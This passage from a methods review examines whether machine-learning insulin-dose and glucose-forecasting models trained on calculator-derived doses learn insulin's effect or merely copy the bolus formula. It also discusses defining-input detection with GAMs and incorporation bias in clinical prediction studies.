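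Hilligoss and Qu estimated that the insulin given for an extra 30 g of carbohydrate lowered glucose by 9.6 mg/dL at two hours. With the settings in the running example, 30 g calls for 2.5 units, which would eventually lower glucose by 125 mg/dL. Some of the insulin has yet to act at two hours, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Hilligoss and Qu urge caution about their estimate. A correlation of only about 0.05 between the unexplained parts of the dose and of the glucose change would reduce it to zero. In a second dataset, with 1,890 meals from 54 adults, the estimate was 1.8 mg/dL and not distinguishable from zero.

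They are more confident in the direct effect of carbohydrate, which was positive in both datasets. The algebra above is a reason for some caution here too, because the direct effect and the insulin effect add up to the total, so any error in one appears in the other with the opposite sign. The total, which corresponds to a − s/12, was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero in both datasets, as expected if people dose roughly in proportion to what they eat.

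### Why a dose model can ignore the target

A forecasting model trained on such data may get the effect of insulin wrong, while a dose model can fit the data without learning that effect at all.

Training with squared error pushes a model towards the average recorded dose among examples with the same inputs. If carbohydrate, current glucose, insulin on board and the pump's settings fix the dose, that average is the formula's dose. The glucose the person later reached then adds no information about the dose, so a model can ignore it and still reach the lowest possible error. In a finite dataset, a model that used it would only fit noise.

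Overrides change this only modestly. In the favourable case from the table, a fifth of doses are randomly 1 unit higher or lower. These overrides contribute a variance of 50² × 0.2 = 500 to later glucose, and noise contributes 40² = 1,600. Later glucose can explain 500/2,100, or about 24%, of the variance in the overrides. The best straight-line rule also moves the dose by only 24% of the amount needed. If the user asks for a glucose level 50 mg/dL lower, which takes 1 more unit, the model adds only 0.24 units.

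The model is doing what it was trained to do when this happens. It estimates which dose a person probably took, given where glucose ended up, and a low result is more often due to noise than to extra insulin. But the patient needs to know which dose would bring glucose to that level.

The difference would barely change the test error. In this example, a model that knows the formula but ignores the target has a typical error of 0.45 units, and adding the best linear term for the target reduces it to 0.39.

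### The three reasons given for OhioT1DM

We can use these calculations to judge Beauchamp and colleagues' three reasons for thinking that their networks had to learn the effect of a bolus.

Giving the network a more specific target than the calculator's range does not by itself prevent it from learning the dosing formula, because nobody used that target to choose the dose. If people had picked a different target before each bolus and dosed to reach it, the target would have been necessary to predict the dose.

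Hiding the pump's settings from the network helps only if they vary in ways that the other inputs do not reveal. If the ratio stays at 12, a network can easily learn it as a constant, especially if the network is tuned to one person. If the ratio differs between breakfast and dinner, the person's average bolus for that part of the day gives a clue. The six-hour history also contains earlier meals and boluses, so a network could infer the ratio of 12 from a 48 g lunch with 4 units. Even when the inputs do not reveal a change in a setting, the change may be related to how much insulin the person needs. Clinicians set a lower ratio for breakfast because people tend to need more insulin in the morning, so comparing breakfasts with dinners mixes the effect of the dose with the effect of the time of day.

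The overrides are the best of the three reasons, since they are real differences in dose that the formula does not explain. But they help most when their size and cause are recorded, and the published count includes neither. The dataset includes heart rate and step counts from wristbands, which might identify some of the exercise, but the networks did not receive them.

So the networks may not have needed to learn how insulin works. They could fit the accepted doses without learning this, and it would have improved the fit for the overridden doses only modestly, unless the overrides were larger or the glucose less noisy than in the example above.

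### Overlap and excitation

Statisticians and control engineers have each developed a way to describe what such data lack.

Statisticians require overlap, which means that every dose the model might have to consider must occur among patients in a similar situation. The earlier patient needs 6.4 units for a 60 g meal at a glucose of 180, while the calculator recommends 5.4. If the record contains some 6.4-unit doses in comparable situations, it provides direct evidence of their effect. If nobody in that situation ever took 8 units, the model will still produce a prediction for 8, but the prediction will depend on the relationship the model assumes between dose and glucose.

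A dose can be common in the data as a whole and still fail this test. In Beauchamp and colleagues' processed records, 811 of 2,894 meals and snacks had no bolus. One person, whose pump records show no carbohydrate entries, accounts for 277 of them. Among the other eleven people, about a fifth of meals and snacks had no bolus, but Beauchamp and colleagues expected most of these to be food eaten to treat low glucose, before exercise, or to prevent a low overnight. They therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if someone skipped the bolus for an ordinary dinner.

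Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it keeps changing over time in enough different ways to determine every parameter of the model. Kirchsteiger, Pölzer and colleagues (2011), in *Direct Continuous Time System Identification of MISO Transfer Function Models*, explained that meals and boluses don't meet this condition because they are isolated events that usually occur together. They thought this might be why, in their experience, many models predicted well over short periods but badly over long ones. In some of those models, insulin and food had no effect on the output, and the accuracy came entirely from past glucose.

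The researchers' own model assumed that the responses to food and insulin each have a fixed shape and occur at different speeds, so the course of glucose after a meal could help separate their effects. That separation is fragile. For one patient who ate the same breakfast on three days, separate fits put the effect of a unit of insulin at 254, 188 and 79 mg/dL. When the researchers added a penalty for differences between days, the three estimates fell to between 68 and 70. The penalty itself pulls the estimates together, so their agreement is not evidence that a value near 69 is right.

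Excitation can come from different kinds of event. *Practical identification of a glucose-insulin dynamics model* (Scharbarg, Califano and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four cases, according to whether there is a meal and whether there is a bolus, and shows that no single case is enough to identify the whole system. The record must therefore be long enough to include several. In the equation above, a meal without insulin gives information about *a* alone, and a bolus without food gives information about *s* alone, if other circumstances are comparable.

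Varying the timing also helps. Lee and Bequette proposed changing the delay between meal and bolus, or changing only one of the two at a time. Beauchamp and colleagues' cleaning step instead fixed the delay at 10 minutes, which removed any real variation in it.

Researchers can also add variation on purpose. *A Closed-loop Artificial Pancreas based on MPC* (Lee and Bequette, 2008) describes an insulin signal made of several overlapping waves, designed to reveal the effect of insulin without pushing glucose far from normal. A cruder version for boluses would add or subtract half a unit at random at each meal. By the formula above, 200 such boluses give a standard error of 5.7, though each change moves glucose about 25 mg/dL. These random changes are unrelated to exercise or illness, so they can't mislead in the way that overrides can. Such an experiment needs clinical supervision and would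 have to exclude situations where an extra half unit could cause low glucose.

### What to compute before training

These figures should come from the examples that reach the model, separately for each task and each person:

- The variance of the dose that the inputs leave unexplained. Predict the recorded dose from every input except the later glucose, using a flexible model, and take the variance of its errors on held-out boluses. This is an upper limit on the useful variation, because it includes hidden settings and imperfections in the prediction.
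- The expected standard error of s, using that variance, the number of separate boluses, and the scatter of glucose after similar meals and doses. Telling a sensitivity of 50 from one of 40 calls for a standard error of 5 or less. With noise of 40 and a variance of 0.2, that takes at least 320 boluses.
- The share of the dose change that a model trained on squared error would make when the target changes, which is s²v / (s²v + noise²), where v is the unexplained variance. The clinician's sensitivity factor can stand in for s.
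- The size of the overrides, and how overridden boluses differ from accepted ones in starting glucose, glucose trend, time of day and recorded activity. Large differences are a warning that the overrides have causes that also affect glucose.
- The number of meals without a bolus, boluses without a meal, and both together, along with the spread of delays between bolus and meal before any cleaning.
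- The number of separate boluses close to each dose the model might recommend, among similar situations. Researchers who reweight the data to make groups comparable often report an effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. It has to refer to the dose. Hilligoss and Qu report 190 out of 199 meals, but their weights balance the amount of carbohydrate, so the figure does not show whether people took different doses for the same meal.

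## Comparing the model with the formula

After training a dose model, researchers can test it cheaply by comparing its error with those of simpler ways to predict the same doses. Beauchamp and colleagues compared their networks only with averages of a person's past boluses. A network can beat an average just by learning that larger meals get larger doses. Four predictions for each held-out dose give a more useful comparison:

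- the dose the formula recommended, with the patient's settings at the time
- a simple regression on the formula's inputs
- the full dose model
- the same model retrained without the target glucose

### Setting up the comparison

The formula's dose should come from the device's log if the log stores recommendations. Beauchamp and colleagues counted how often people departed from the recommendations, so they had the data to calculate the formula's error and could have done so with little extra work.

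If the log doesn't include the device's recommendations, the researcher has to rebuild the device's version of the formula, including any limits. The calculator in *AIDCare*, a prototype diabetes app, never recommends less than zero or more than a set maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10 units and the patient from the earlier examples eats 120 g of carbohydrate at a glucose of 180, with no insulin on board. The standard formula gives 11.4 units, but the device recommends 10. If the patient takes 10, a researcher who left out the maximum would wrongly record an override of −1.4 units.

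Trend adjustments can cause the same mistake. *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* describes a trial in which 25 people used a standard calculator and then one that also adjusts for the glucose trend. In the second phase, of the doses that people took as recommended, a median of 86% included the sensor reading and its trend. Comparing these doses with the plain formula would misclassify many of them as overrides.

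The regression predicts the dose from carbohydrate, glucose and insulin on board. Fitting it to the same patient's accepted doses would give coefficients of 1/12 per gram, 1/50 per mg/dL and −1 per unit on board. Estimates close to these confirm that the formula produced the labels. If the settings change during the day, the coefficients must change too. A regression doesn't need the stored settings, and it can learn simple habits, such as always taking 10% extra for meals. It may therefore predict doses better than the formula while containing no information about what insulin does.

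The last comparison requires retraining the network without the target, because setting the target to zero would give the network a value that was absent from its training data. Both versions need the same data, the same amount of tuning and several random starting points. Beauchamp and colleagues trained ten networks per person, enough to show how much the error varies by chance, but never removed the target.

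### Why a better model can have a higher error

Take the favourable case from the previous section, in which people randomly override a fifth of doses by 1 unit up or down, one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the noise is 40 mg/dL. Suppose three models all know the formula exactly. They differ only in how they use the glucose the person later reached. The table gives their typical errors (RMSE) in units:

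| Model | Accepted doses | Overrides | All doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the formula and ignores later glucose | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Makes the best straight-line use of later glucose | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Uses the patient's true response to insulin | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last model estimates the dose that would have led to the later glucose. When exercise or stress moves glucose by 40 mg/dL, the model attributes the change to 0.8 units of insulin, so its error is the highest of the three. Choosing the model with the lowest error would rule out the only one that would change the dose correctly when a user asks for a different target.

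This makes the published error for OhioT1DM hard to interpret. With the meal known, the better network's RMSE was 0.89 units. If people overrode the formula for a fifth of those meal boluses, the formula's RMSE would be √0.2 times the typical size of an override. The two errors would be equal only if the typical override was about 2 units, which is large in a dataset where the average bolus is 4.5 units. If overrides were smaller, the formula would have predicted the doses better than the network did. Even then, the network could be either an inaccurate copy of the formula or a model that responds to later glucose, including its noise.

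### What the patterns of error support

| Pattern on held-out doses | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the target does not change the error | The target did not help to predict the dose | Whether these data could have shown a benefit |
| Removing the target raises the error | The model uses later glucose | Whether it raises the dose when asked for lower glucose |
| The regression does as well as the full model | The formula's inputs are enough to predict the dose | Whether the two models give the same dose each time |
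| The full model beats the formula, with or without the target | The model has learned why people override some doses | Whether it has learned anything about insulin |
| The full model does worse than the formula | Little by itself | Whether it copies badly or follows later glucose |

Before drawing a conclusion from the first pattern, the researcher should check how large a difference to expect. In the example above, it is only 0.06 units. With the 271 meal boluses that Beauchamp and colleagues had in their 30-minute test, the expected improvement in squared error would be about 3.6 times its standard error, so a test would probably detect it. With the 30 or so boluses from one person, the improvement would be only 1.2 times its standard error, and a test could easily miss it.

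The second pattern can appear in a model that has the effect of insulin backwards. If the data come from people who take less insulin before exercise, as in the earlier example, a model could reduce its error by learning that smaller doses go with lower glucose later. It would then recommend less insulin to a user who asked for a lower glucose level.

If a regression is as accurate as the full model, the full model may add little. Similarly, a simple pressure threshold turned out to predict low blood pressure as well as an elaborate index did. But two models can have the same average error and still disagree on individual doses, so it is better to compare their outputs directly or fit a simple surrogate model to the full model's outputs.

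### Overrides are the most informative cases

When a person accepts the recommendation, the formula's dose is exactly right, so these cases can only favour a copy. Overrides are more informative because a copy and the recorded dose then differ. For each override, subtract the formula's dose from the recorded dose, and then from the model's dose. The following numbers are made up for illustration:

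| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dose minus formula | +1 | −1 | +2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Model's dose minus formula | +0.1 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The slope of the best line through the origin measures how far the model moves with the person. It is the sum of the products of each pair, divided by the sum of the squares in the upper row:

slope = (0.1 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.15) / (1 + 1 + 4 + 0.25 + 2.25) = 0.7 / 8.5 = 0.08

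The slope is 0 for a model that copies the formula and 1 for a model that follows the recorded doses. This model's slope is 0.08, so it is close to copying the formula. Its RMSE on these five doses is 1.20 units, barely better than the formula's 1.30.

However, a model trained on squared error can't be expected to reach a slope of 1. With the same sensitivity and noise as before, if overrides of this size made up a fifth of the boluses, the best linear estimate from later glucose would have a slope of about 0.35. The illustrated model's slope of 0.08 is about a quarter of that. If the noise were 80 mg/dL, the best possible slope would be about 0.12, and a slope of 0.08 would be weak evidence of copying.

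A high slope can also be misleading. Overrides may follow a second rule, such as always taking 1 unit less at bedtime. A model that receives the time of day can learn this rule and have a slope near 1 without learning anything about insulin. The remedy is to compare its slope with that of the same model retrained without the target. If both slopes are 0.6, the target contributed nothing.

Mistakes in rebuilding the formula also push the slope towards 1. In the example with the 10-unit maximum, a model that copies the device perfectly outputs 10 units, and the patient also took 10. If a researcher wrongly calculates the formula's dose as 11.4 units, the model's output and the patient's dose both differ from it by −1.4, so the model appears to follow the patient even though it only copies the device. Using the device's logged recommendations instead of rebuilding the formula avoids this problem.

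Some overrides are clinical mistakes, but this does not matter for a model that receives the glucose the person later reached as its target. If 3 extra units led to a glucose of 50, the right dose for a target of 50 includes those 3 units. A model that receives no target and only recommends a dose would repeat the mistake by following the override, so a low slope might be safer.

There may also be very few overrides. In the calculator trial, people using the standard version took a median of 89% of their boluses exactly as recommended, and gave themselves 6.4 boluses a day. At these rates, a ten-day test period contains about 7 boluses that differ from a recommendation or were taken without one. A quarter of participants took at least 98% of their boluses as recommended, which leaves about one other bolus in ten days.

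### The matching test for forecasters

A forecaster has no recorded dose to compare with a formula, but researchers can still retrain it without some of its inputs. Shakeri (2025), in *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon*, defined a measure for this:

gain = error of the glucose-only model − error of the model with all inputs

The added inputs are insulin, meals and activity. Both models have to come from the same family and be trained and tested the same way, because otherwise the gain could reflect a better network or better tuning. A gain near zero means the added inputs barely improved the forecast.

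Across published studies, Shakeri found that adding these inputs typically lowered the RMSE by 5 to 10% at 30 minutes and by 10 to 20% at 60 minutes. The paper calls these gains alarmingly small, and its abstract describes the gain as typically near zero. The abstract understates the 60-minute gain, since a 10 to 20% lower RMSE means a 19 to 36% lower squared error. An average over all forecasts also doesn't show when the inputs help. If they cut the error by 30% in the quarter of forecasts that follow a meal or bolus, and did nothing for the rest, the overall gain would be only about 7%. Reporting the gain separately for the hours after a meal or bolus would show such a difference.

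In a forecaster that Zhu and colleagues tested on OhioT1DM in 2023, glucose and the time of day accounted for more than 90% of the total input importance. According to Shakeri, removing insulin, meals and exercise lowered the model's RMSE by about 0.3 mg/dL. Zhu and colleagues reported errors of 19.09 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 32.31 mg/dL at 60 minutes, so the change is less than 2% of either. Shakeri does not give the forecast horizon or uncertainty for this change. The result is better read as showing no measurable benefit from the extra inputs than as evidence that they did harm.

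Another of Shakeri's examples doesn't fit the definition. In Borle and colleagues' 2021 study of 47 people, a model with several inputs had an average error of 48.65 mg/dL, compared with 52 mg/dL for always predicting the patient's mean glucose. This shows that the forecasts were poor, but measuring what insulin and meals added would require a comparison with a glucose-only model of the same family.

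The gain from adding inputs also differs between studies. Hakim, Mahmud and colleagues (2024), in *Significant of Blood Glucose Time-Series Forecasting with Temporal Fusion Transformer Model*, compared the same type of network with and without added inputs. The inputs lowered its error from 10.08 to 9.18 mg/dL at 30 minutes but raised it from 12.34 to 14.33 mg/dL at 60 minutes, although the gain usually increases with the prediction horizon. Nemat, Khadem and Elliott (2024), in *Data-driven blood glucose level prediction in type 1 diabetes*, noted that the limited earlier work on the choice of inputs had reached different conclusions.

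A falling error does not show whether a model has learned the patient's response or the dosing formula either. *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based Models for Multi-Horizon Blood Glucose Prediction* (2025) reports a 30-minute error of 15.6 mg/dL on OhioT1DM, well below the 2023 figure, for a network that uses glucose, insulin and meals. Shakeri lists it among the promising designs that nobody has yet put through a standard test of the gain.

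### Why the gain may be small

Shakeri offers three explanations. First, networks can extend a smooth glucose signal more easily than they can learn from rare boluses that act over several hours. Second, the records are unreliable, and insulin doses depend on what people expect their glucose to do. Mealtimes are often wrong by 15 to 30 minutes and carbohydrate estimates by 20 to 40%. Third, insulin sensitivity varies about tenfold between people, so a model trained on everyone's data may not fit any one person well.

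All three explanations are plausible, but Shakeri's paper reviews other studies and does not test them against one another. Finan and colleagues' simulation without exercise or stress gives some outside support to the explanation based on data. The contrast between ridge regression and the other models in MetaboNet-Bench suggests that model design matters too.

The gain can also be small when nothing is wrong with the model. With the right settings, the effects of a meal and its bolus largely cancel out, so a perfect forecaster and a glucose-only model might often make similar predictions. Shakeri recognises that such records may not contain enough variation to identify the effects, but one cannot tell from the gain whether this is the cause or the network is ignoring its inputs.

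A small gain therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that a forecaster makes little use of insulin and meal data. It isn't evidence that the forecaster learned the dosing formula, because it learns to predict sensor readings, which don't come from a formula.

A large gain also does not show that the forecaster has learned the effect of insulin. *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) describes a forecaster that clearly responded when the researchers changed the planned insulin. Its predicted glucose first rose and then fell, and it fell further at higher doses. The paper warns against reading this as cause and effect, because isolated correction boluses occurred in only about a third of cases. The model did better on timing. For a 40 g meal with 3 units of insulin, it predicted a smaller glucose rise when the person took the insulin before eating.

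Shakeri recommends reporting the gain at several horizons with confidence intervals. That would reveal forecasters that make little use of insulin and meals, but researchers would still need to check the direction and size of the response.

### A bolus study based on causal graphs

Contreras-Jiménez and colleagues set out to calculate boluses using causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Their published model estimates the effect of a bolus but does not output a dose, and they leave a model that recommends boluses to future work. They report no dose error and no comparison with the conventional formula, so their results do not show whether a model built this way would dose accurately or only reproduce the formula.

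The researchers' graphs contain traces of the formula. Both before and after they added medical constraints, the algorithm drew arrows to the bolus from carbohydrate and current glucose, which are two of the formula's inputs. When they repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets, the arrow from glucose to bolus had a stability of 0.96. They interpret this arrow as an expected causal effect, which is reasonable, but the effect is on the person's choice of dose. A dose model needs the arrow from the bolus to later glucose. They describe that arrow as consistent too, but they don't include it in their table of stability scores.

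They also tested their estimate of the bolus's effect by adding a random variable as an imaginary common cause. The estimate barely changed, from 0.05432 to 0.05436, and they took this as a sign of robustness. But adding a random variable should not change an estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. The test cannot detect a real hidden common cause, such as exercise the person was planning.

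The recorded doses came from HUPA-UCM, a public Spanish dataset of 25 people. *ACTIVE-GLU*, a study of physical activity that used the same dataset, reports that 56% of them used pumps and 44% took injections, so the doses probably came from several methods. *A Longitudinal Multimodal Dataset of Type 1 Diabetes* says its meal and insulin entries were self-reported and their timing was not checked, although it has only 10 participants.

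Contreras-Jiménez and colleagues list no recommended doses, carbohydrate ratios or sensitivity factors among their variables, so nobody could calculate the formula's dose or identify the overrides from those variables alone. A future dose model trained on these variables could be compared with a regression on carbohydrate, glucose and an estimate of insulin on board, but not with the formula each person used.

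## Finding inputs from which the label was computed

A researcher has to know the formula's inputs to fit a regression on them. Often the labels come from a hospital database or another team's code, and nobody on the project knows exactly how they were produced. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, described a way to find defining inputs from the data alone. They developed it for diagnoses, and it needs some changes to work for insulin doses.

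### Diagnoses that come from a formula

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Researchers usually label it in hospital records using Sepsis-3, a definition that experts agreed on in 2016. It requires a suspected or confirmed infection together with worsening organ function. Hagmann and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 22 studies on predicting sepsis with machine learning, all but one of which used rules of this kind to make their labels.

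Sepsis-3 measures organ function with the SOFA score, which gives points for six organ systems. The liver's points depend only on bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears from the blood: 0 points up to 1.2 mg/dL, 1 up to 1.9, 2 up to 5.9, 3 up to 11.9, and 4 above that. The kidneys get one score for creatinine (another waste product) and one for urine output, and the higher score counts. For patients with no known earlier organ problems, Sepsis-3 requires a total of at least 2. Suspected infection also follows a rule, based on when staff first gave antibiotics and first drew blood for culture.

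A model that receives bilirubin can therefore predict the liver score perfectly by learning four cut-offs. It will fail for patients without a bilirubin measurement, and it can't reveal any new sign of liver failure.

### The two steps

The procedure relies on generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM predicts the label by adding up one curve for each input:

liver score = constant + f₁(bilirubin) + f₂(platelets) + … + noise

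The data determine the shape of each curve, which can be a straight line, a staircase or anything in between. For a yes-or-no label, the sum gives a transformed probability instead of the label. Because the curves are separate, a researcher can plot each one and see what its input contributes. A flat curve at zero means the input contributes nothing.

The procedure needs two measures of a GAM. Deviance explained shows how well it fits, from 0% for a model that always predicts the average to 100% for an exact fit. With a numerical label and normally distributed noise, it is

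1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when always predicting the average)

Effective degrees of freedom measure complexity as roughly the number of values the model estimates from the data, reduced because its curves are smoothed, so a wavy curve counts for more than a straight one.

In step 1, the researcher starts with a list of candidate inputs, such as those that correlate most strongly with the label, then fits GAMs to different combinations of them and looks for a fit close to 100%. If several combinations fit equally well, the researcher chooses the one with the fewest effective degrees of freedom.

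In step 2, the researcher adds the other candidates to the winning model. If their curves are all flat, the inputs from step 1 are defining. This test distinguishes defining inputs from other strong predictors, which leave some variation in the label for the remaining candidates to explain.

### Results for 620 intensive-care patients

Hagmann and colleagues tested the procedure on data from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany, with about 323,000 measurement points for training and 81,000 for testing. They computed the labels themselves, so they knew which inputs the procedure should find.

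| Label | Defining inputs found | Fit without them | Fit with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver SOFA score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney SOFA score | Creatinine and 24-hour urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

For the liver score, the other candidates were platelets, two liver enzymes and a clotting test. Each had a clear effect in the model without bilirubin, but its curve became flat when bilirubin was added. The bilirubin curve rose in steps at exactly the cut-offs in the official definition, so the GAM recovered the scoring rule as well as the input.

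The kidney score is harder to reproduce because a GAM adds its curves, while the definition takes the higher of two scores. A patient with 3 points for creatinine and 3 for urine should get 3, but adding them would give 6. The best GAM can only approximate the definition, and it reaches 95%. The curves for the four other candidate inputs were still flat.

The Sepsis-3 definition uses the SOFA score, yet the SOFA curve went flat and suspected infection alone gave a fit of 98%, because nearly everyone in this unit had failing organs. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below 2, so 98.1% of them were labeled as sepsis. A flat curve therefore shows that an input adds almost nothing in these data, but the rule behind the labels may still use it. In a hospital ward with many infected patients whose organs work well, a model that had learned to label every infection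 as sepsis would be wrong much more often.

The remaining input also partly reflects what doctors thought, since it depends on their orders for antibiotics and blood cultures. Yang and colleagues accept such outcomes as legitimate to predict, as long as researchers interpret them in light of how they were produced.

### Why the other curves should go flat

Step 2 relies on a statistical property called consistency. An estimation method is consistent if its estimate becomes more likely to be close to the true value as the data grow, provided the method can represent the true model. If a rule computes the label from bilirubin alone, the true model has a staircase-shaped curve for bilirubin and a flat curve at zero for every other input, and a consistent method will approach those curves as the data grow.

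The argument depends on several assumptions:

- A sum of curves can represent the labelling rule, at least approximately. The kidney score breaks this assumption, so its flat curves are an encouraging result without a guarantee behind it.
- Only one set of curves fits the data. If two inputs always move together, the GAM can shift the effect from one to the other without changing its predictions.
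- There are enough data. The 323,000 measurement points come from at most 620 people, and repeated measurements of one person carry less information than the same number from different people.
- The GAM uses splines, which are smooth curves joined from short pieces. Statisticians have proved consistency for these but, as of 2023, not for versions that use a neural network for each curve.

### Testing a trained network

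The same procedure works on a trained model, even if the researcher has no access to its training data or internal workings. The researcher runs the model on test cases and treats its outputs as the labels.

Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the liver score from 43 inputs, including bilirubin. It was 97% accurate on the test data. A GAM using only bilirubin reproduced 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the curves for the other inputs were flat. They then trained a second network without bilirubin. The best GAM for that network explained only 39% of the variation, and several inputs had an effect.

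They also withheld bilirubin from the first network at test time by setting it to its average value for every patient. The network then predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of patients whose true score was 0. A copy of the official table would do the same if the average bilirubin fell in the lowest band.

Hagmann and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the definition and no alternative to it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to judge. The network trained without bilirubin had to rely on the other inputs, and it was also only 76% accurate, no better than always answering 0. The fit of 26% shows that those inputs carry some information, but accuracy is too crude a measure to detect it when most scores are 0.

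All these experiments predicted the score at the time of the measurements. Hagmann and colleagues expect the same problem when a model predicts a later score, because today's bilirubin predicts tomorrow's well, especially if missing values are filled by repeating the last one. They did not test this. They suggest keeping the labelling separate from the inputs, or forecasting the measurements and then applying the definition to the forecasts.

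### Applying the procedure to doses

For one patient with fixed settings, the standard bolus formula is a sum of curves, one per input, so a GAM should reproduce the accepted doses almost exactly, as a regression would. A GAM can also fit doses from a calculator that corrects only for glucose above the target, because that rule only adds a bend to the glucose curve.

The trouble starts when a researcher pools patients, because the formula divides carbohydrate by a ratio that differs between them. Take two patients with ratios of 12 and 6 who each eat meals of 30 g and 60 g, with glucose at target and no insulin on board. Their doses are 2.5 and 5 units for the first patient, and 5 and 10 for the second. Here is how well different additive models can fit these four doses:

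| Inputs to the GAM | Deviance explained | Typical error (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 47% | 2.0 |
| Carbohydrate and ratio, as separate curves | 95% | 0.6 |
| Carbohydrate divided by ratio, as one input | 100% | 0 |

Separate curves fail because they add the same amount for the second patient at every meal, but the real difference is 2.5 units for the small meal and 5 for the large one. In the first row, any input that differs between the two patients, such as body weight, would seem to matter because it stands in for the missing ratio. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the dose depends on more than the formula.

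There are two ways to avoid this. One is to fit a separate GAM for each patient and each period in which the settings stay the same. The other is to supply the formula's terms as inputs: carbohydrate divided by the carbohydrate ratio, the distance from target divided by the sensitivity factor, and insulin on board. But some pumps subtract insulin on board only from the correction and don't let the correction fall below zero as a result. This combines two inputs in a way that no sum of curves can match. A maximum dose has the same effect. In those cases, the model should take the device's whole recommendation as a single input.

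Even common overrides can have little effect on the fit. In the OhioT1DM data, meal boluses had a standard deviation of about 3 units, or a variance of about 9. If people randomly overrode a fifth of them by 1 unit, the formula would still explain about 98% of the variance, so a fit that high doesn't justify ignoring the overrides.

It is more useful to test the dose model's outputs, with the target glucose among the candidate inputs. But the overall fit is a poor guide here too. With the same overrides, and the sensitivity and noise from the earlier examples, the formula's inputs would reproduce 100% of the variation in the outputs of a pure copy, 99.5% for a model that makes the best straight-line use of later glucose, and about 91% for one that uses the patient's true response. So a researcher should look at the target's own curve. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the curve should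 fall by 1 unit for every 50 mg/dL that the target rises. A flat line suggests that the model ignores the target.

Withholding an input used to compute the label was informative for the liver score but would not be for doses, because setting carbohydrate to its average would ruin the predictions of both a good dose model and one that had merely copied the dosing formula.

### When a flat curve is misleading

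Collinearity can make an input look irrelevant even though the model uses it. Suppose a dose model receives both insulin on board and the time since the last bolus. For someone who takes similar doses at every meal, the two carry nearly the same information. The GAM may assign the whole effect to one and fit a flat curve for the other, regardless of which one the dose model uses. At short horizons, the target is similarly collinear with starting glucose, because glucose after 30 minutes is usually close to where it started.

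The researcher can try to predict the flat input from the other inputs. If the prediction is close, the researcher can learn little from the input's flat curve. The researcher can also refit the GAM on resampled boluses, since a different collinear input may have the flat curve in each sample, and can drop each input in turn. If dropping either of two inputs barely changes the fit but dropping both makes it much worse, they are substitutes, and the researcher can't tell from the data which one the model uses.

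Inputs that hardly vary can also have flat curves, as the SOFA score did in Mannheim. If someone nearly always eats with no insulin on board, the curve for insulin on board will be flat, even though the calculator subtracts it every time.

### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers knew a form of this problem, which they call incorporation bias, before machine learning made it common. It arises when the result of a test contributes to the diagnosis used to judge that test. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study on whether a hand x-ray can predict surgery for a broken finger. Surgeons look at the x-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the x-ray will seem more accurate than it is.

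PROBAST, a checklist for judging studies of prediction models, has included a question about this since 2019. The original version, reprinted in *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma*, includes the question "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?" A 2021 review, *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, answered yes for only 90 of 152 machine-learning models. Some of the other 62 were described in papers that gave too little information to tell, so they can't all be counted as cases of incorporation bias.

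The question has since been reworded. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, replaced the old checklist with one that also covers artificial intelligence. Question 3.3 now reads: "Were outcome assessments made without use or knowledge of predictor data?" The word "use" covers labels made by a formula. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who did not help to develop the tool, say in their Chinese guide, *PROBAST+AI*, that reviewers should answer no if the predictors helped to define the outcome. For recorded insulin doses that followed a calculator, the answer is no.

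The new wording is easier to overlook, as Zou and colleagues' worked example shows. They answer yes to question 3.3 for a sepsis model, saying that the definition of sepsis did not include the predictors. But they list the outcome as Sepsis-3 or another clinical standard, and the model's inputs include systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Sepsis-3 uses the SOFA score, which includes mean arterial pressure, an average derived from those two inputs. If the labels followed Sepsis-3, the answer should have been no.

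Moons and colleagues let the reviewer decide how much a single "no" matters, while Zou and colleagues treat one as normally enough to rate that part of a study as high risk. The checklist's entry for "data leakage" does not cover the problem, because it defines the term as development data getting into the evaluation.

### How much defining inputs raise the score

Studies from 2026 found effects ranging from almost nothing to a perfect score. Several measure performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it.

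*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports accuracies of 92.5 to 97.5% for models without leakage, and 98.75 to 100% when the inputs included parts of the disease's definition. All these figures are multiples of 1.25 points, which would fit a test set of 80 people, so some of the gains may reflect only two or three more patients classified correctly. Every model with the defining inputs also had a perfect AUC, which is stronger evidence than the gains in accuracy.

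In *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables* (2026), a panel of physicians decided which patients had sepsis. A model that included some of the information the panel had used reached an AUC of 0.85. With only two blood tests, neither of which the panel had used, the model reached 0.83. *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) concerns a fall in blood calcium after surgery on the parathyroid glands. The usual definition of the syndrome includes the level of an enzyme after surgery, and the model's main input was the level of the same enzyme before surgery. Removing the enzyme and phosphate from the definition lowered the AUC only from 0.933 to 0.912.

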